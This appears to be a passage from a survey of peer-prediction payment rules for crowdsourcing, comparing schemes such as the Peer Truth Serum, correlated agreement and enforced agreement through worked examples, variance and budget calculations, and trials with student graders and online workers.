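The diner who had a good meal now does best by telling the truth, as do diners who had excellent or poor meals. Two diners agree on "excellent" twice as often as they would if their meals were unrelated. This raises the index of "excellent", so the reward for a match is 7.07, compared with 10 under PTS.

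The indices, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.38, 0.13 and 0.49. These are close to the weights of 0.39, 0.13 and 0.48 that made diners honest under PTS, but the requester can measure the indices from the reports without knowing what diners believe.

### What the rule requires

The proof assumes a *homogeneous population*, in which everyone who does a task draws from the same distribution of answers. This assumption can fail for matters of taste. Suppose 70% of viewers like every action film and dislike every drama, the other 30% do the reverse, and there are equally many films of each kind. "Like" and "dislike" then have the same index, 0.539. A drama fan knows that only 30% of viewers like a drama, so her expected reward is 0.56 if she says she liked it and 1.30 if she says she disliked it.

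Kamble and colleagues suggest first asking viewers which kind of film they prefer, then comparing only people with similar tastes. They also recommend asking more objective questions, as the rental site Airbnb does when it asks guests about cleanliness and ease of check-in. In the 2023 paper's empirical tests, the incentives withstood mild subjectivity and observational bias. The theory also assumes that a person's answers on different tasks are independent, which is false if a bad mood affects all her ratings on one day.

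The batch must also be large. Kamble and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium once there are enough tasks, but that number can be high when some answers are rare. Two diners both report "excellent" at only 2% of restaurants. With 50 other restaurants in the batch, there is a 36% chance that no sampled pair agrees on "excellent", in which case a match on it pays nothing. Under PTSC, the answer only has to appear in the reports, and the chance that "excellent" is missing from 50 reports on different restaurants is about 0.5%.

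The 2018 draft proves that honesty is approximately the best-paid equilibrium among those in which everyone uses the same strategy. The published abstract's claim is similarly limited, to "large classes of natural equilibria". As in PTSC, people can earn more in an equilibrium that treats one task differently. If all customers of a single handyman say "no" about him and everyone is honest about the others, each of his customers earns 2.81 for that report. This is an equilibrium because, in a large batch, their reports hardly change the index, and anyone who says "yes" instead matches nobody.

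### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, keep the flat reward for a match and deduct agreement between different tasks. Suppose a customer rates handymen 1 and 2, and her peer rates handymen 1 and 3. She earns 1 if they agree about handyman 1, and loses 1 if her answer about handyman 2 equals the peer's answer about handyman 3. Neither of them knows which comparison will earn the reward. On average she earns

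Pr(match on the same task) − Pr(match on different tasks).

Honest customers of the handyman earn 0.7025 − (0.725² + 0.275²) = 0.101 on average. If everyone says "yes", reports match both within and across tasks, so the payment is zero. Guessing also earns zero on average, because reports that ignore the task agree equally often within and across tasks.

The excess agreement on an answer x is Pr(both x) − Pr(x)², which is 0.0506 for "yes" and also for "no". The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, which corrects by subtraction, adds the two, so both answers contribute equally to the reward. PTSC first divides each by the answer's frequency, giving 0.0506/0.725 + 0.0506/0.275 = 0.254, and "no" accounts for almost three quarters of that total.

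Dasgupta and Ghosh allow workers to differ in ability, which the square root rule does not. In their model each task has a correct answer, "high" or "low". A worker who makes an effort finds it with probability p, and one who makes no effort is right half the time. If a share h of tasks is "high" and the peer is right with probability q, their formula for the average reward simplifies to

2h(1 − h) × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1).

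Two graders who are right 90% and 70% of the time earn 0.16 each if half the essays are good. If 95% are good, they earn only 0.03, so the requester needs to know some limit on how lopsided the tasks are before choosing a multiplier. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than honest effort, as long as workers treat all tasks alike. They also prove that, with a large enough multiplier, everyone guessing is no longer an equilibrium if there is any chance that a worker's peer is reliably honest. The requester does not need to know which workers are reliably honest.

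### Correlated agreement

The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule was designed for two answers. With more, people can gain by merging related ones. The table gives the excess probability of each pair of meals, meaning the probability of the pair minus the product of the two answer frequencies:

| | Peer "good" | Peer "excellent" | Peer "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own "good" | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Own "excellent" | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
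| Own "poor" | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

If only identical answers match, honest diners earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.06. If all diners call good meals excellent, pairs of one good and one excellent meal also match, so the diners earn 0.08.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* introduced correlated agreement, which removes this gain by paying for such pairs. Two reports count as a match if their excess probability is positive, even if they differ. The requester then deducts matches between different tasks as before. Honest diners earn the sum of all the positive entries, which is also 0.08.

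No pair of strategies can earn more than honest reporting, even if the two people use different strategies. The rule multiplies each entry by 1 if their reports match and 0 otherwise, and honest reporting includes every positive entry and no negative ones. Guessing earns zero because every row and column sums to zero. With two positively correlated answers, the rule is the same as that of Dasgupta and Ghosh, so the handyman's customers again earn 0.101.

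However, the diners have no reason to separate good meals from excellent ones. The two rows have the same signs, so either report earns the same reward. *Informed Truthfulness* proves that no rule of this kind can separate such answers using only the signs of the correlations. The square root rule does separate them, but it assumes a homogeneous population.

Related answers are common in practice. *Informed Truthfulness* examined 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from 17 online courses. One grader's choice of a grade made a peer less likely to choose any other grade in only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and in none with more. For instance, a grader who gives an essay two points out of five has reason to expect a peer to give it three. In roughly half of the 104 questions, no two grades had the same pattern of positive and negative correlations, so correlated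 agreement could distinguish all the grades.

If the requester knows the signs, correlated agreement needs only two people and three tasks. Otherwise the requester can split the tasks in half and use the reports from each half to estimate the signs for the other. The number of tasks needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of possible answers. Kamble, Shah and colleagues object that such rules require a prohibitive number of evaluations from each person. The objection is weaker if everyone has the same pattern of correlations, because the requester can then pool reports from many pairs.

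### When people see more than they can report

All these rules assume that what a person sees is one of the available answers. But the handyman comes four minutes late, or forty, and the customer decides whether that counts as "on time". The same problem made the line between "high" and "low" essays drift under output agreement. Frongillo and colleagues find that subtraction keeps the essays from all ending up with the same grade, but the teacher still cannot choose where the line falls.

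In the earlier bell-curve example, suppose the teacher sets a strict line at 1, which 24% of impressions exceed. A grader whose impression is almost exactly 1 thinks there is a 34% chance that her peer's exceeds it. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, her expected reward is the chance that her peer gives the same report minus that report's overall frequency, so she expects to gain 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10 by reporting "high" and to lose 0.10 by reporting "low".

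A grader just below the line therefore gains 0.20 by ignoring the instructions, while graders who follow them earn only 0.11 on average. For the same reason, any grader whose impression is above 0.27 does better by reporting "high". As graders switch, the effective line falls until it settles at 0, where half of all reports are "high" and a borderline grader expects her peer to report "high" with probability one half.

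Frongillo and colleagues find the same outcome for a robust version of the Bayesian Truth Serum and for the DMI mechanism, which scores the joint pattern of two people's answers across several tasks. If the distribution is skewed, the line settles nearer the longer tail. If essays fall into three well-separated groups, the line can be stable in either gap, so the teacher has some choice.

The paper does not cover popularity weighting, but we can extend its reasoning:

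- Under PTSC, the borderline grader divides 0.34 by 0.24 and 0.66 by 0.76, and again prefers "high". With two answers, this comparison always gives the same result as subtraction, so the line also drifts to 0.
- PTS with fixed weights behaves like output agreement. If R(high) stays at 24%, the reward for "high" does not fall as more graders choose it, and eventually everyone does.
- Under the square root rule, the borderline grader expects 1.02 for "high" and 0.83 for "low". The line falls here too, but only graders with impressions above about 0.7 have a reason to switch at first.

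The reports are still useful after the drift to 0, because "high" still indicates a better essay. But a teacher who wanted to identify the best quarter of the class gets half the class instead.

Frongillo and colleagues propose asking for more grades than the teacher needs. In the same example, they use correlated agreement with four grades and count neighbouring grades as a match. The lines between grades settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The teacher can then choose any one of these lines and count every grade above it as "high", which makes about 70%, 50% or 30% of reports "high".

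These results come from a mathematical model and were not tested on real graders. They also assume that graders know the distribution well enough to notice when a borderline essay is worth misreporting.

### The rules compared

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) groups output agreement, PTS, the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule and correlated agreement as "peer agreement mechanisms", because each pays an average of simple scores that take only a few values. The table adds PTSC and the square root rule. The conditions in the table assume that people see one of the available answers. The requester can rescale any of the rules, so amounts can be compared only within a row.

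| Rule | Payment | Condition for honesty | Handyman: all honest | Handyman: all "yes" | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 1 for a match | Self-dominating beliefs | 0.70 (not an equilibrium) | 1 | One task, two people |
| PTS | 1/R(x) for a match on x | Self-predicting beliefs, R close to the prior | 1.25 | 1.38 | One task, two people, and R in advance |
| PTSC | 1/R(x) − 1 for a match on x, −1 otherwise | Self-predicting beliefs | 0.25 | 0 | Many similar tasks, two people on each |
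| Square root agreement rule | 1/√A(x) for a match on x | Homogeneous population | 1.11 | 1 | Many similar tasks, two people on each; more tasks than PTSC if some answers are rare |
| Dasgupta-Ghosh | 1 for a match, minus 1 for a match across tasks | Two positively correlated answers | 0.10 | 0 | Three tasks, at least two per person |
| Correlated agreement | As Dasgupta-Ghosh, but positively correlated answers also match | Same signs of correlation for every pair of people; related answers may tie | 0.10 | 0 | Three tasks if the signs are known, otherwise many |

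## Variance, budget and attitudes to risk

Popularity weighting pays far more for a rare match than for a common one, so a person's pay depends a lot on luck. The comparison so far has used average rewards, which are a good guide for people who answer many questions and don't mind risk. For other people, and for a requester with a limited budget, the size and spread of single payments matter too. Figures below without a named source are our own calculations.

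### How much of the pay is luck

Suppose a person reports x without doing the task, her peer is honest, and R is correct. She earns 1/R(x) with probability R(x) and nothing otherwise. Her average payment is 1 and the average of its square is R(x) × 1/R(x)² = 1/R(x), so the variance is

1/R(x) − 1.

The variance of the payment is 0.38 for someone who always says "yes" about the handyman, 2.64 for someone who always says "no", and 99 for someone who guesses an answer that only 1% of people give. Subtracting 1 from every payment, as PTSC does, leaves the variance unchanged.

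An honest customer earns 1.38 with probability 0.576, 3.64 with probability 0.126, and nothing otherwise. Her earnings average 1.25 with a variance of 1.19. The standard deviation is therefore 1.09, more than four times her effort margin of 0.25.

Over n answers, her expected lead over someone who always says "yes" is 0.254n, while the standard deviation of the difference between them is √(1.19 + 0.38) × √n, or 1.25√n. If the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, she is 95% likely to be ahead once the lead reaches 1.645 standard deviations:

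n = (1.645 × 1.254 / 0.254)² ≈ 66.

After ten answers, she has only about a 74% chance of being ahead. Against someone who always says "no", she needs about 160 answers to be 95% sure of being ahead.

Radanovic and colleagues note that when there are few possible answers, a worker's total pay is very likely to be close to its expected value after a reasonable number of tasks. With many possible answers, they think the requester would also have to reduce the variance, perhaps by using correlations between answers.

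The square root agreement rule limits the variance of honest pay. A match on x pays 1/√A(x) and happens with probability A(x), so each answer adds 1 to the average squared payment, however rare it is. With N possible answers, the variance is therefore at most N − 1. Under PTSC, the answer x adds Pr(peer x | I saw x) / R(x) to that average, which is 50 if 1% of people give the answer and half of their peers agree. For the handyman's customers, the square root rule lowers the standard deviation from 1.09 to 0.87. But it lowers the effort margin by more, so an honest customer needs about 118 answers to be 95% sure of beating someone who always says "yes".

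### Averaging, rescaling and capping

If several people did the same task, the requester can average a worker's payment over all of them. Radanovic and colleagues point out that this reduces the variance without changing the expected reward, so the incentives stay the same. It does not remove all the luck. A handyman's customers tend to have similar experiences, and a customer still can't control which handyman she gets. With k peers, the variance of honest pay is

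0.19 + 1.00/k.

Using four peers lowers it to 0.44, and an honest customer then needs about 26 answers instead of 66 to be 95% sure of beating someone who always says "yes". Even with unlimited peers, she needs about 12. With four peers, the platform has to collect five reports about each handyman instead of two, so a fixed number of reports covers fewer handymen.

The requester can also rescale the payments. Faltings and colleagues suggest multiplying them by the frequency of the rarest answer, which keeps every payment within a fixed range. If the most that the platform will pay is 1, a match on "no" pays 1 and a match on "yes" pays 0.38. Rescaling reduces the effort margin to 0.07 and shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so honest customers still need 66 answers. The margin would be far smaller if the rarest answer had a frequency of 1%.

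A cap reduces only the largest payments. If the platform pays at most 2 for a match, a customer who saw "no" still earns more on average by saying so (0.92) than by lying (0.75), but lying pays more if the cap is below about 1.62. A cap of 2 also reduces the effort margin from 0.25 to 0.05, because honest customers now earn 1.05 on average and someone who always says "yes" still earns 1. A cap on total pay, which Radanovic and colleagues used in a trial with student graders, distorts single answers less, but it removes the incentive for anyone who expects to reach it.

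### What effort costs the requester

Suppose a worker needs c in payment to make up for the effort of answering properly. Under PTSC, the handyman's customers have an effort margin of 0.254, so the platform has to multiply the payments by at least c/0.254 = 3.94c. If it uses this minimum and can charge people for mismatches, it spends c per answer on average, just enough to cover the effort. But a customer loses 3.94c whenever she and her peer disagree, which happens in 30% of cases.

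Radanovic and colleagues suggest collecting this loss in advance as a participation fee. Such losses can also keep out people who do poor work. In the model of Witkowski and colleagues, penalties for disagreement mean only people above a certain ability take part.

Most platforms can't charge their workers, so no payment can be negative, a requirement called *limited liability*. To meet it, the platform has to add 3.94c to every payment, which raises its average spending to 4.94c per answer. The largest payment, for a match on "no", is 14.3c. People who guess earn 3.94c per answer, the same amount an honest customer earns after subtracting the cost of her effort.

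Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *High-Effort Crowds*, give an example of how large this extra cost can be. A worker who makes full effort scores 10 on average, one who makes 90% of that effort scores 9.9, and the lowest possible score is 0. Full effort costs the worker $10 and the lower effort $9, so the requester must pay $10 per point to make the last 0.1 points worth earning. Workers then earn $10 on average if the requester can first subtract 9 points from everyone's score, but $100 if it can't because some payments would be negative.

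If a rule pays guessers 1 on average and has an effort margin of m, the requester spends c(1 + m)/m per answer under limited liability. The table gives the results for the handyman and for the plumber, whose clients were also honest under output agreement:

| Rule | Handyman: average payment | Handyman: largest payment | Plumber: average payment | Plumber: largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | No multiplier works | No multiplier works | 14.6c | 18.2c |
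| PTSC, or PTS with the right R | 4.9c | 14.3c | 3.1c | 8.3c |
| Square root agreement rule | 7.0c | 17.7c | 4.4c | 9.5c |
| Dasgupta-Ghosh | 10.9c | 19.8c | 6.6c | 11.1c |

Popularity weighting can save money even where a flat reward would work, because output agreement gives the plumber's clients an effort margin of only 0.055. The saving disappears if both answers are equally common, since PTS then pays the same for agreement on either.

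### The most that workers can extract

A requester can also limit its total spending by measuring R from the reports. Suppose a batch contains M reports, and a share R(x) of them give the answer x. Each of those M × R(x) reports earns at most 1/R(x) before the multiplier, so together they earn at most M. With N possible answers, the whole batch earns at most N × M, or an average of N per report, whatever the workers do. For the handyman question, this is 2 per report, or about 7.9c with the multiplier above.

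The bound is approximate because PTSC leaves out the worker's own report when it measures R. If an answer occurs only twice in the batch, the two reports can together earn almost 2M.

Individual payments have no such limit. If only two out of 10,000 reports are "no" and both are about the same handyman, each earns 9,999 before the multiplier. PTS with fixed weights doesn't limit the total either, since everyone could agree on an answer with a published frequency of 1% and earn 100 each.

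### An auction for the multiplier

The requester usually doesn't know c, which differs between workers. Radanovic and colleagues propose an auction before the work starts. Each worker bids the multiplier at which PTSC would just cover her effort. The requester turns away a fixed share of the workers, those with the highest bids, and sets the multiplier for the rest below the rejected bids. Each task needs at least two workers after this step, so a requester that turns away 60% must start with at least five per task.

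Suppose five workers have effort costs of $1, $1.50, $2, $3 and $4, and each expects the same effort margin as the handyman's customers. They bid 3.94, 5.91, 7.88, 11.8 and 15.8. The requester accepts the two lowest bids and sets the multiplier just below the third, so each accepted worker expects to earn about $2. Neither can raise her pay by bidding more, because the bids of the rejected workers determine the multiplier. A worker who bids less than her true figure risks working at a loss.

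Radanovic and colleagues prove that honest bids followed by honest work form an equilibrium if even a careless answer takes a little effort and workers can't pay each other. If workers can pay each other, a group could all bid high and split the gains. Turning away a larger fraction of workers makes this harder, because the group has to be larger than that fraction to push the multiplier above everyone else's bids.

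The auction depends on negative payments. If the requester raised payments enough to avoid them, a worker could profit from guessing at almost any multiplier, so her bid would no longer reveal her cost of careful work. *Sequential Peer Prediction* replaces the auction with posted prices. The requester offers a reward, examines the resulting labels, and learns over time which reward level works best. This model assumes only two effort levels and a single distribution of effort costs.

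### Cautious workers and prize-seekers

The proofs for these rules assume that people are risk-neutral. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that a payment of w is worth w^t to a person. If t is 1 she is risk-neutral, and if it is lower she is risk-averse. Under PTS, a match on x is then worth

(1/R(x))^t = R(x)^(−t).

The smaller t is, the less she values the extra pay for rare answers. At t = 0 all matches are worth the same to her, as under output agreement. A customer who saw "no" tells the truth if

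0.459 / 0.275^t > 0.541 / 0.725^t,

which holds when t is above 0.17. Below that, risk aversion is strong enough for the common answer to attract her again, and she says "yes". The incentive to make an effort weakens well before this point. At t = 0.5, honesty is worth only 8% more than always saying "yes", compared with 25% for a risk-neutral customer.

Risk-seeking customers have the opposite problem. When t is above 1.40, even a customer who saw "yes" prefers to say "no" for the chance of a large payment.

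These limits apply to someone who judges each payment separately. If she answers many questions and cares about the total, the risks partly cancel out and she acts more like a risk-neutral person. A requester who knew t could pay R(x)^(−1/t), which makes a match worth 1/R(x) to the person answering. At t = 0.5, a match on "no" would pay 13.2 and a match on "yes" 1.9. But people differ in t, and the requester can't observe it.

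People may also care more about winning a prize, getting a grade or reaching a cut-off than about how much they earn. An honest customer gets the largest PTS payment only if she and her peer both saw "no", which has a probability of 0.126. If she always says "no", her probability of getting that payment rises to 0.275.

With more answers, it depends on how high the cut-off is. Suppose the platform gives a bonus to anyone who earns more than a certain amount over ten answers:

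| Amount needed for the bonus | Chance for an honest customer | Chance if she always says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 | 23.6% | 11.1% |
| More than 20 | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Always saying "no" lowers her average but makes very high totals more likely, so it pays only if the bonus is hard to get.

### Stochastic dominance

Zhang, Pennock, Xu and Schoenebeck, in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, look for rules under which honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. A rule has this property, which they call *stochastically dominant truthfulness*, if for every score s and every other strategy

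Pr(score of at least s if honest) ≥ Pr(score of at least s with the other strategy),

provided that the peer is honest. A person then does best by being honest whether she wants a high average, a prize or just a pass mark.

Output agreement satisfies this when beliefs are self-dominating. Each question gives either a match or no match, so the strategy with the best average also has the best chance of reaching any given score. PTS does not satisfy it, because always giving the rarest answer makes the top payment more likely, as with the handyman.

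Correlated agreement can fail at the other end of the scale. Suppose two customers have each hired the same two handymen, and the rule uses each handyman once for the reward and once for the deduction. An honest customer gets the lowest possible score, −1, if her two reports differ and her peer disagrees with both. The probability of this is 2 × 0.14875², or 4.4%. A customer who always gives the same answer never gets this score, so someone who only wants to avoid it would prefer that strategy to honesty.

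Any truthful rule with bounded scores can be made stochastically dominant by paying in lottery tickets, an idea that Miller and colleagues had suggested for risk-averse raters. The requester converts a score S into a probability,

(S − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score),

and the person wins a fixed prize with that probability. She either wins or doesn't, so all she can improve is her chance of winning, which is highest when her expected score is highest. With one PTS answer about a handyman, a match on "no" wins for certain and a match on "yes" wins 38% of the time. An honest customer has a 34.5% chance overall, and a guesser 27.5%.

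### Sensitivity

A single lottery for a whole day's work adds a lot of luck. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* measures the damage by *sensitivity*, which Zhang and Schoenebeck introduced in *High-Effort Crowds*. Sensitivity is the rate at which a person's expected score rises with her effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. Effort here means the share of questions she works on. She answers the rest at random, giving each answer with its usual frequency.

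If a participant answers n questions under output agreement, using one lottery for the total divides the sensitivity by √n. Zhang, Pennock and their co-authors therefore also try *partition rounding*, which uses a separate lottery for each question, or for each small group of questions if the rule needs several to calculate a score. The participant's final score is the share of lotteries she wins. With K groups, partition rounding is √K times as sensitive as a single lottery based on the same kind of score.

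For 100 handymen and a customer who makes a full effort, we get these figures:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Stochastically dominant? |
|---|---|---|
| PTS without lotteries | 2.3 | No |
| PTS, one lottery for the total | 0.15 | Yes |
| PTS, a lottery for each question | 1.5 | Yes |
| Correlated agreement, a lottery for each pair of questions | 0.7 | Yes |
| Enforced agreement, 72 "yes" and 28 "no" | 2.1 | Yes |
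| Enforced agreement, 50 of each | 1.6 | Yes |

A sensitivity of 2.3 means that working on every question instead of none raises the expected score by 2.3 standard deviations. Lotteries reduce the sensitivity of PTS most when one answer is rare, because a match on a common answer then earns only a small chance of winning the prize. Correlated agreement is even less sensitive because it uses half of its questions only for deductions.

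### Enforced agreement

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* introduces *enforced agreement*, a rule that needs no lotteries for yes-or-no questions. The requester decides in advance how many of a person's answers should count as "yes" and how many as "no". If the person gives too many of one, the requester switches randomly chosen answers of that kind until the counts are right, then pays a flat reward for each answer that matches the peer's.

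Suppose the target for ten handymen is seven "yes" and three "no", and a customer reports nine "yes" and one "no". The requester picks two of her "yes" reports at random and scores them as "no". She can't gain by saying "yes" more often, because the requester will score the extra "yes" reports as "no".

She can still choose which handymen get which answer, and she does best by answering honestly. Suppose she swaps her answers about two handymen, one who came on time and one who came late. Her "yes" then matches with probability 0.541 instead of 0.795, and her "no" with probability 0.205 instead of 0.459. Any dishonest strategy amounts to such swaps, so as long as the two people's signals are positively correlated, it can't raise her chance of reaching any given number of matches. The requester doesn't need to know the true frequencies.

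The proof also shows that honesty is not strictly best, since a customer with nine "yes" signals could change two of them at random and earn exactly as much. The guarantee assumes that the peer is honest. If all customers always say "yes" about 100 handymen and the target is 72 "yes", each gets 72 matches, while honest customers get about 69. With a target of 50, those who always say "yes" get 50 matches and honest customers get about 57, so the less sensitive target gives people less reason to coordinate.

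Enforced agreement doesn't extend well to more than two answers. With three, it is stochastically dominant only if, for each answer, the peer is equally likely to have seen it whichever of the other two the agent saw. If the requester knows how signals are correlated, it can choose the changes that maximize the expected number of matches. Honesty then gives the highest average score, but not always the best chance of reaching a given score. In the tests with more than two answers, PTS with a lottery for each question was the most sensitive stochastically dominant rule.

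Chen and colleagues extend the approach to people who rank several items. In simulations with two standard models of how people form rankings, honest reports were more likely than random ones to reach any given payment. They also used 25 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which they treated as honest, and these generally had the most favourable payments too.

### Tests with crowdsourcing data

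*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* compares the rules by simulating workers with error rates taken from two sets of real answers. In one set, 18 people judged whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. They gave the correct label 91% of the time for one type of compound and 72% for the other. In the other set, 110 people chose one of four labels for the sentiment of 300 tweets, and were right between 67% and 87% of the time, depending on the correct label.

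For yes-or-no questions, enforced agreement was the most sensitive stochastically dominant rule unless the two answers were almost equally common. It did better than PTS with lotteries once either answer's frequency was more than about three percentage points from 50%. Even with a target of half "yes" and half "no", which requires no knowledge of the frequencies, enforced agreement beat PTS with lotteries in most settings.

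A second simulation measured the budget. Fifty workers each did 50 of 500 tasks, with five workers per task and error rates taken from the chemical data. The cost of effort rose with the square of effort, and payments could not be negative. The requester could pay in proportion to the score or pay a fixed bonus to workers who scored above the 75th percentile. Truthful rules in general are sure to keep workers truthful only under proportional pay, while stochastically dominant rules also do so under a bonus.

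The more sensitive a rule was, the less the requester had to spend for a given level of effort. Enforced agreement with a bonus cost the least, particularly when the target was the true frequencies. Bonuses had the largest advantage over proportional pay when the requester wanted a lot of effort, because harder work makes the scores more accurate.

The handyman example shows why a bonus saves money. PTSC with proportional pay costs 4.9c per answer under limited liability, and a guesser would earn most of that too. Suppose instead that each customer rates 100 handymen under enforced agreement, with a target of 72 "yes". Anyone who scores above the 75th percentile of honest scores gets a bonus. A guesser has about a 0.3% chance of scoring that high, so a bonus of about 405c is enough, and the platform spends about 1.0c per answer. But three quarters of honest customers then earn nothing for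 100 answers, which many would not accept. If the cut-off is at the 25th percentile, three quarters of them earn about 149c each, and the platform still spends only about 1.1c per answer.

### Tournaments

Zhang and Schoenebeck study prizes that depend on rank. If the requester can ignore whether people want to take part, the cheapest way to get a given effort is to give everything to the top worker. But if ten workers each put in $10 worth of effort to compete for a single $80 prize, each expects to win $8 and so loses $2 by taking part. A larger prize would also change how hard they work, so the requester needs a different design. In a large group, the best one is to give equal prizes to more of the top workers.

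A prize for the top worker also rewards strategies that lower a worker's average score but make the score more variable. Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that adding enough random noise to everyone's score restores honesty. The noise makes differences in variability unimportant, while a lower average still reduces the chance of winning. It also makes winning depend less on the score, so the prizes have to be larger. In simulations with 52 workers and 1,000 tasks, tournaments still cost much less than proportional pay. The theory assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that all workers are equally able.

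Stochastic dominance alone does not make tournaments safe from dishonesty. The rule compares workers' answers with one another, so their scores are correlated, and a dishonest worker may improve her chance of finishing ahead of the others even if her own score is less likely to reach any given level. Zhang, Pennock and their co-authors leave the design of rules for tournaments as an open problem.

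## What trials with graders, workers and sensors found

Researchers have tested popularity-weighted rewards on online workers, students and poll participants, and have calculated what pollution sensors would earn under them. Only the trials with people can show whether anyone responds to the incentives, because in the sensor studies the researchers chose the reporting strategies themselves and calculated the pay for each. The 2025 sensitivity simulations and the replicator-dynamics study by Shnayder and colleagues are also calculations.

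### Counting devices in a crowd

Flat rewards for agreement can improve people's work when no answer is an obvious guess. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, describe an experiment by Huang and Fu in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching a random peer improved the workers' accuracy more than a bonus for matching a known answer did. All the answers in such tasks were about equally likely in advance, so the workers had no common answer to default to.

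Faltings and colleagues gave workers on Mechanical Turk a misleading one. The workers looked at a photograph of a crowd and counted the visible cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones. The correct number was 34. Some workers also read that, according to earlier data, images showed 60 devices on average. Psychologists call the expected effect *anchoring*: people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. These were the results without any bonus:

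| Number in the instructions | Mean error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.07 |
| The correct number | 2.94 |
| 60 | 5.63 |

Answers shifted towards 60 but did not cluster at 60, so most workers were not just copying the number. Asking more workers does not remove this kind of error, because they tend to err in the same direction.

A flat reward gives workers no reason to resist the anchor, since their peers have read the same instructions. PTS gives them a reason by paying more for agreement on less expected answers. Its formula is hard to explain to workers, so Faltings and colleagues replaced it with approximate payments that created similar incentives. Every scheme paid about five cents on average. They report that PTS corrected the bias and increased accuracy by up to 80%, and that workers found it difficult and unnatural to predict other people's answers, as the Bayesian Truth Serum requires.

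The 80% is the largest improvement they found, not the average. The task also suited the rule because the anchored answers were too high. Any payment that discouraged answers near 60 could have brought them closer to 34, even if nobody counted more carefully.

### Grading quizzes at EPFL

Radanovic and colleagues tested PTSC on students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university. In each of three quizzes, students filled in missing code and looked for mistakes in a program. They then graded one another's work using the correct solutions. For missing code, a grader chose one of three or four descriptions of the student's solution. For each mistake in the program, the grader reported whether the student had missed it, found it, or found and corrected it. Teaching assistants graded the same work, so the researchers could count the students' grading errors.

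Graders earned bonus points towards their course grade under one of three schemes:

- Flat pay gave the maximum bonus to everyone who took part.
- Output agreement divided the maximum equally among a grader's reports and paid each share only if a peer agreed.
- PTSC paid half of such a share, divided by R(x), for a match on x, and nothing otherwise. If the total exceeded the maximum bonus, the grader received the maximum.

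A match on an answer that half the graders gave earned the same reward under PTSC as under output agreement. The researchers measured R separately for each question. They split the students into three groups and rotated the schemes so that each group used a different one for each quiz.

In the first two quizzes, each student graded four partial solutions, and the schemes did not differ significantly. For the third quiz, Radanovic and colleagues raised the number to ten, with these results:

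| Scheme | Students | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| PTSC | 16 | 6.88% |
| Output agreement | 16 | 10.48% |
| Flat pay | 14 | 11.98% |

Ten partial solutions required about 25 to 30 reports, so a student made roughly two errors under PTSC and three under the other schemes. PTSC differed significantly from output agreement (p = 0.026) and from flat pay (p = 0.0497), though the second p-value was just under the usual limit of 0.05. Output agreement and flat pay did not differ significantly (p = 0.56).

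This evidence is encouraging but weak. With three comparisons, a common correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.017, which neither difference meets. The researchers also increased the workload only after finding no effect in two quizzes. This was reasonable because students have more reason to cut corners when there is more to grade, but it gave them another chance to find an effect. Each scheme had only one group of volunteers in the third quiz, so the PTSC group may have contained more careful graders. Rotating the schemes would have evened this out only if the effect had appeared in several quizzes.

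The cap also weakened the incentive. A student who guessed every answer could expect half the maximum bonus. If three answers were in use and honest graders always agreed, an honest grader would average 1.5 times the maximum before the cap. That grader could guess on half the questions and still average the full bonus. Real graders sometimes disagreed, so they had less room to be careless, but the payments alone may not explain the lower error rate. Each scheme also had its own tutorial, which may have affected how carefully students worked.

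### Online polls and peer betting

In *Swissnoise* (2014), Garcin and Faltings compared peer prediction with prediction markets on an online polling platform. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Someone must learn the outcome to settle the contracts. Garcin and Faltings found that peer prediction performed about as well and suited a much wider range of questions. But researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers become known, so the comparison does not show how accurate peer prediction is on other questions.

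Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, correct for expected popularity by subtraction. Before a yes-or-no question, the requester announces what share of people it expects to give each answer. A person then earns

(share who gave her answer − announced share for that answer) × a constant.

Suppose the platform announces that it expects 27.5% of the handyman's customers to say "no". A customer who saw "no" thinks 45.9% of the others did too, so with a constant of 1 she expects to earn 0.184 by saying "no" and to lose 0.184 by saying "yes". A customer who saw "yes" expects to earn 0.070 by answering honestly. On average, honest customers earn 0.101, the same as under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, and guessers earn nothing. Peer betting needs only one question, unlike that rule, but everyone must accept the announced shares as a fair expectation.

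In the first of two experiments, 210 American students on Prolific, a website for online studies, each did ten tasks. In each task they saw two boxes of yellow and blue balls, and a virtual coin toss had chosen one as the "actual" box. They knew roughly how many balls of each colour each box held and had to pick a box. Before picking, they could see one ball from the actual box if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits, which let the researchers observe effort directly.

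One group received a flat £3.25. A second group received the same £3.25, but also gained 20p for each correct pick and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third group received £3.25 plus peer-betting payments. For instance, if the announced share for a box was 60% and 82% of the others picked it, each person who picked it gained 22p.

Peer betting made students 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting than flat pay did, and payment for correct picks made them 23 points more likely. So peer betting had nearly two thirds of the effect of paying for correct picks, without using the correct answers. In all three groups, students who saw a ball usually picked the box it pointed to, so the experiment tested whether people would work for information but gave them little reason to lie about it.

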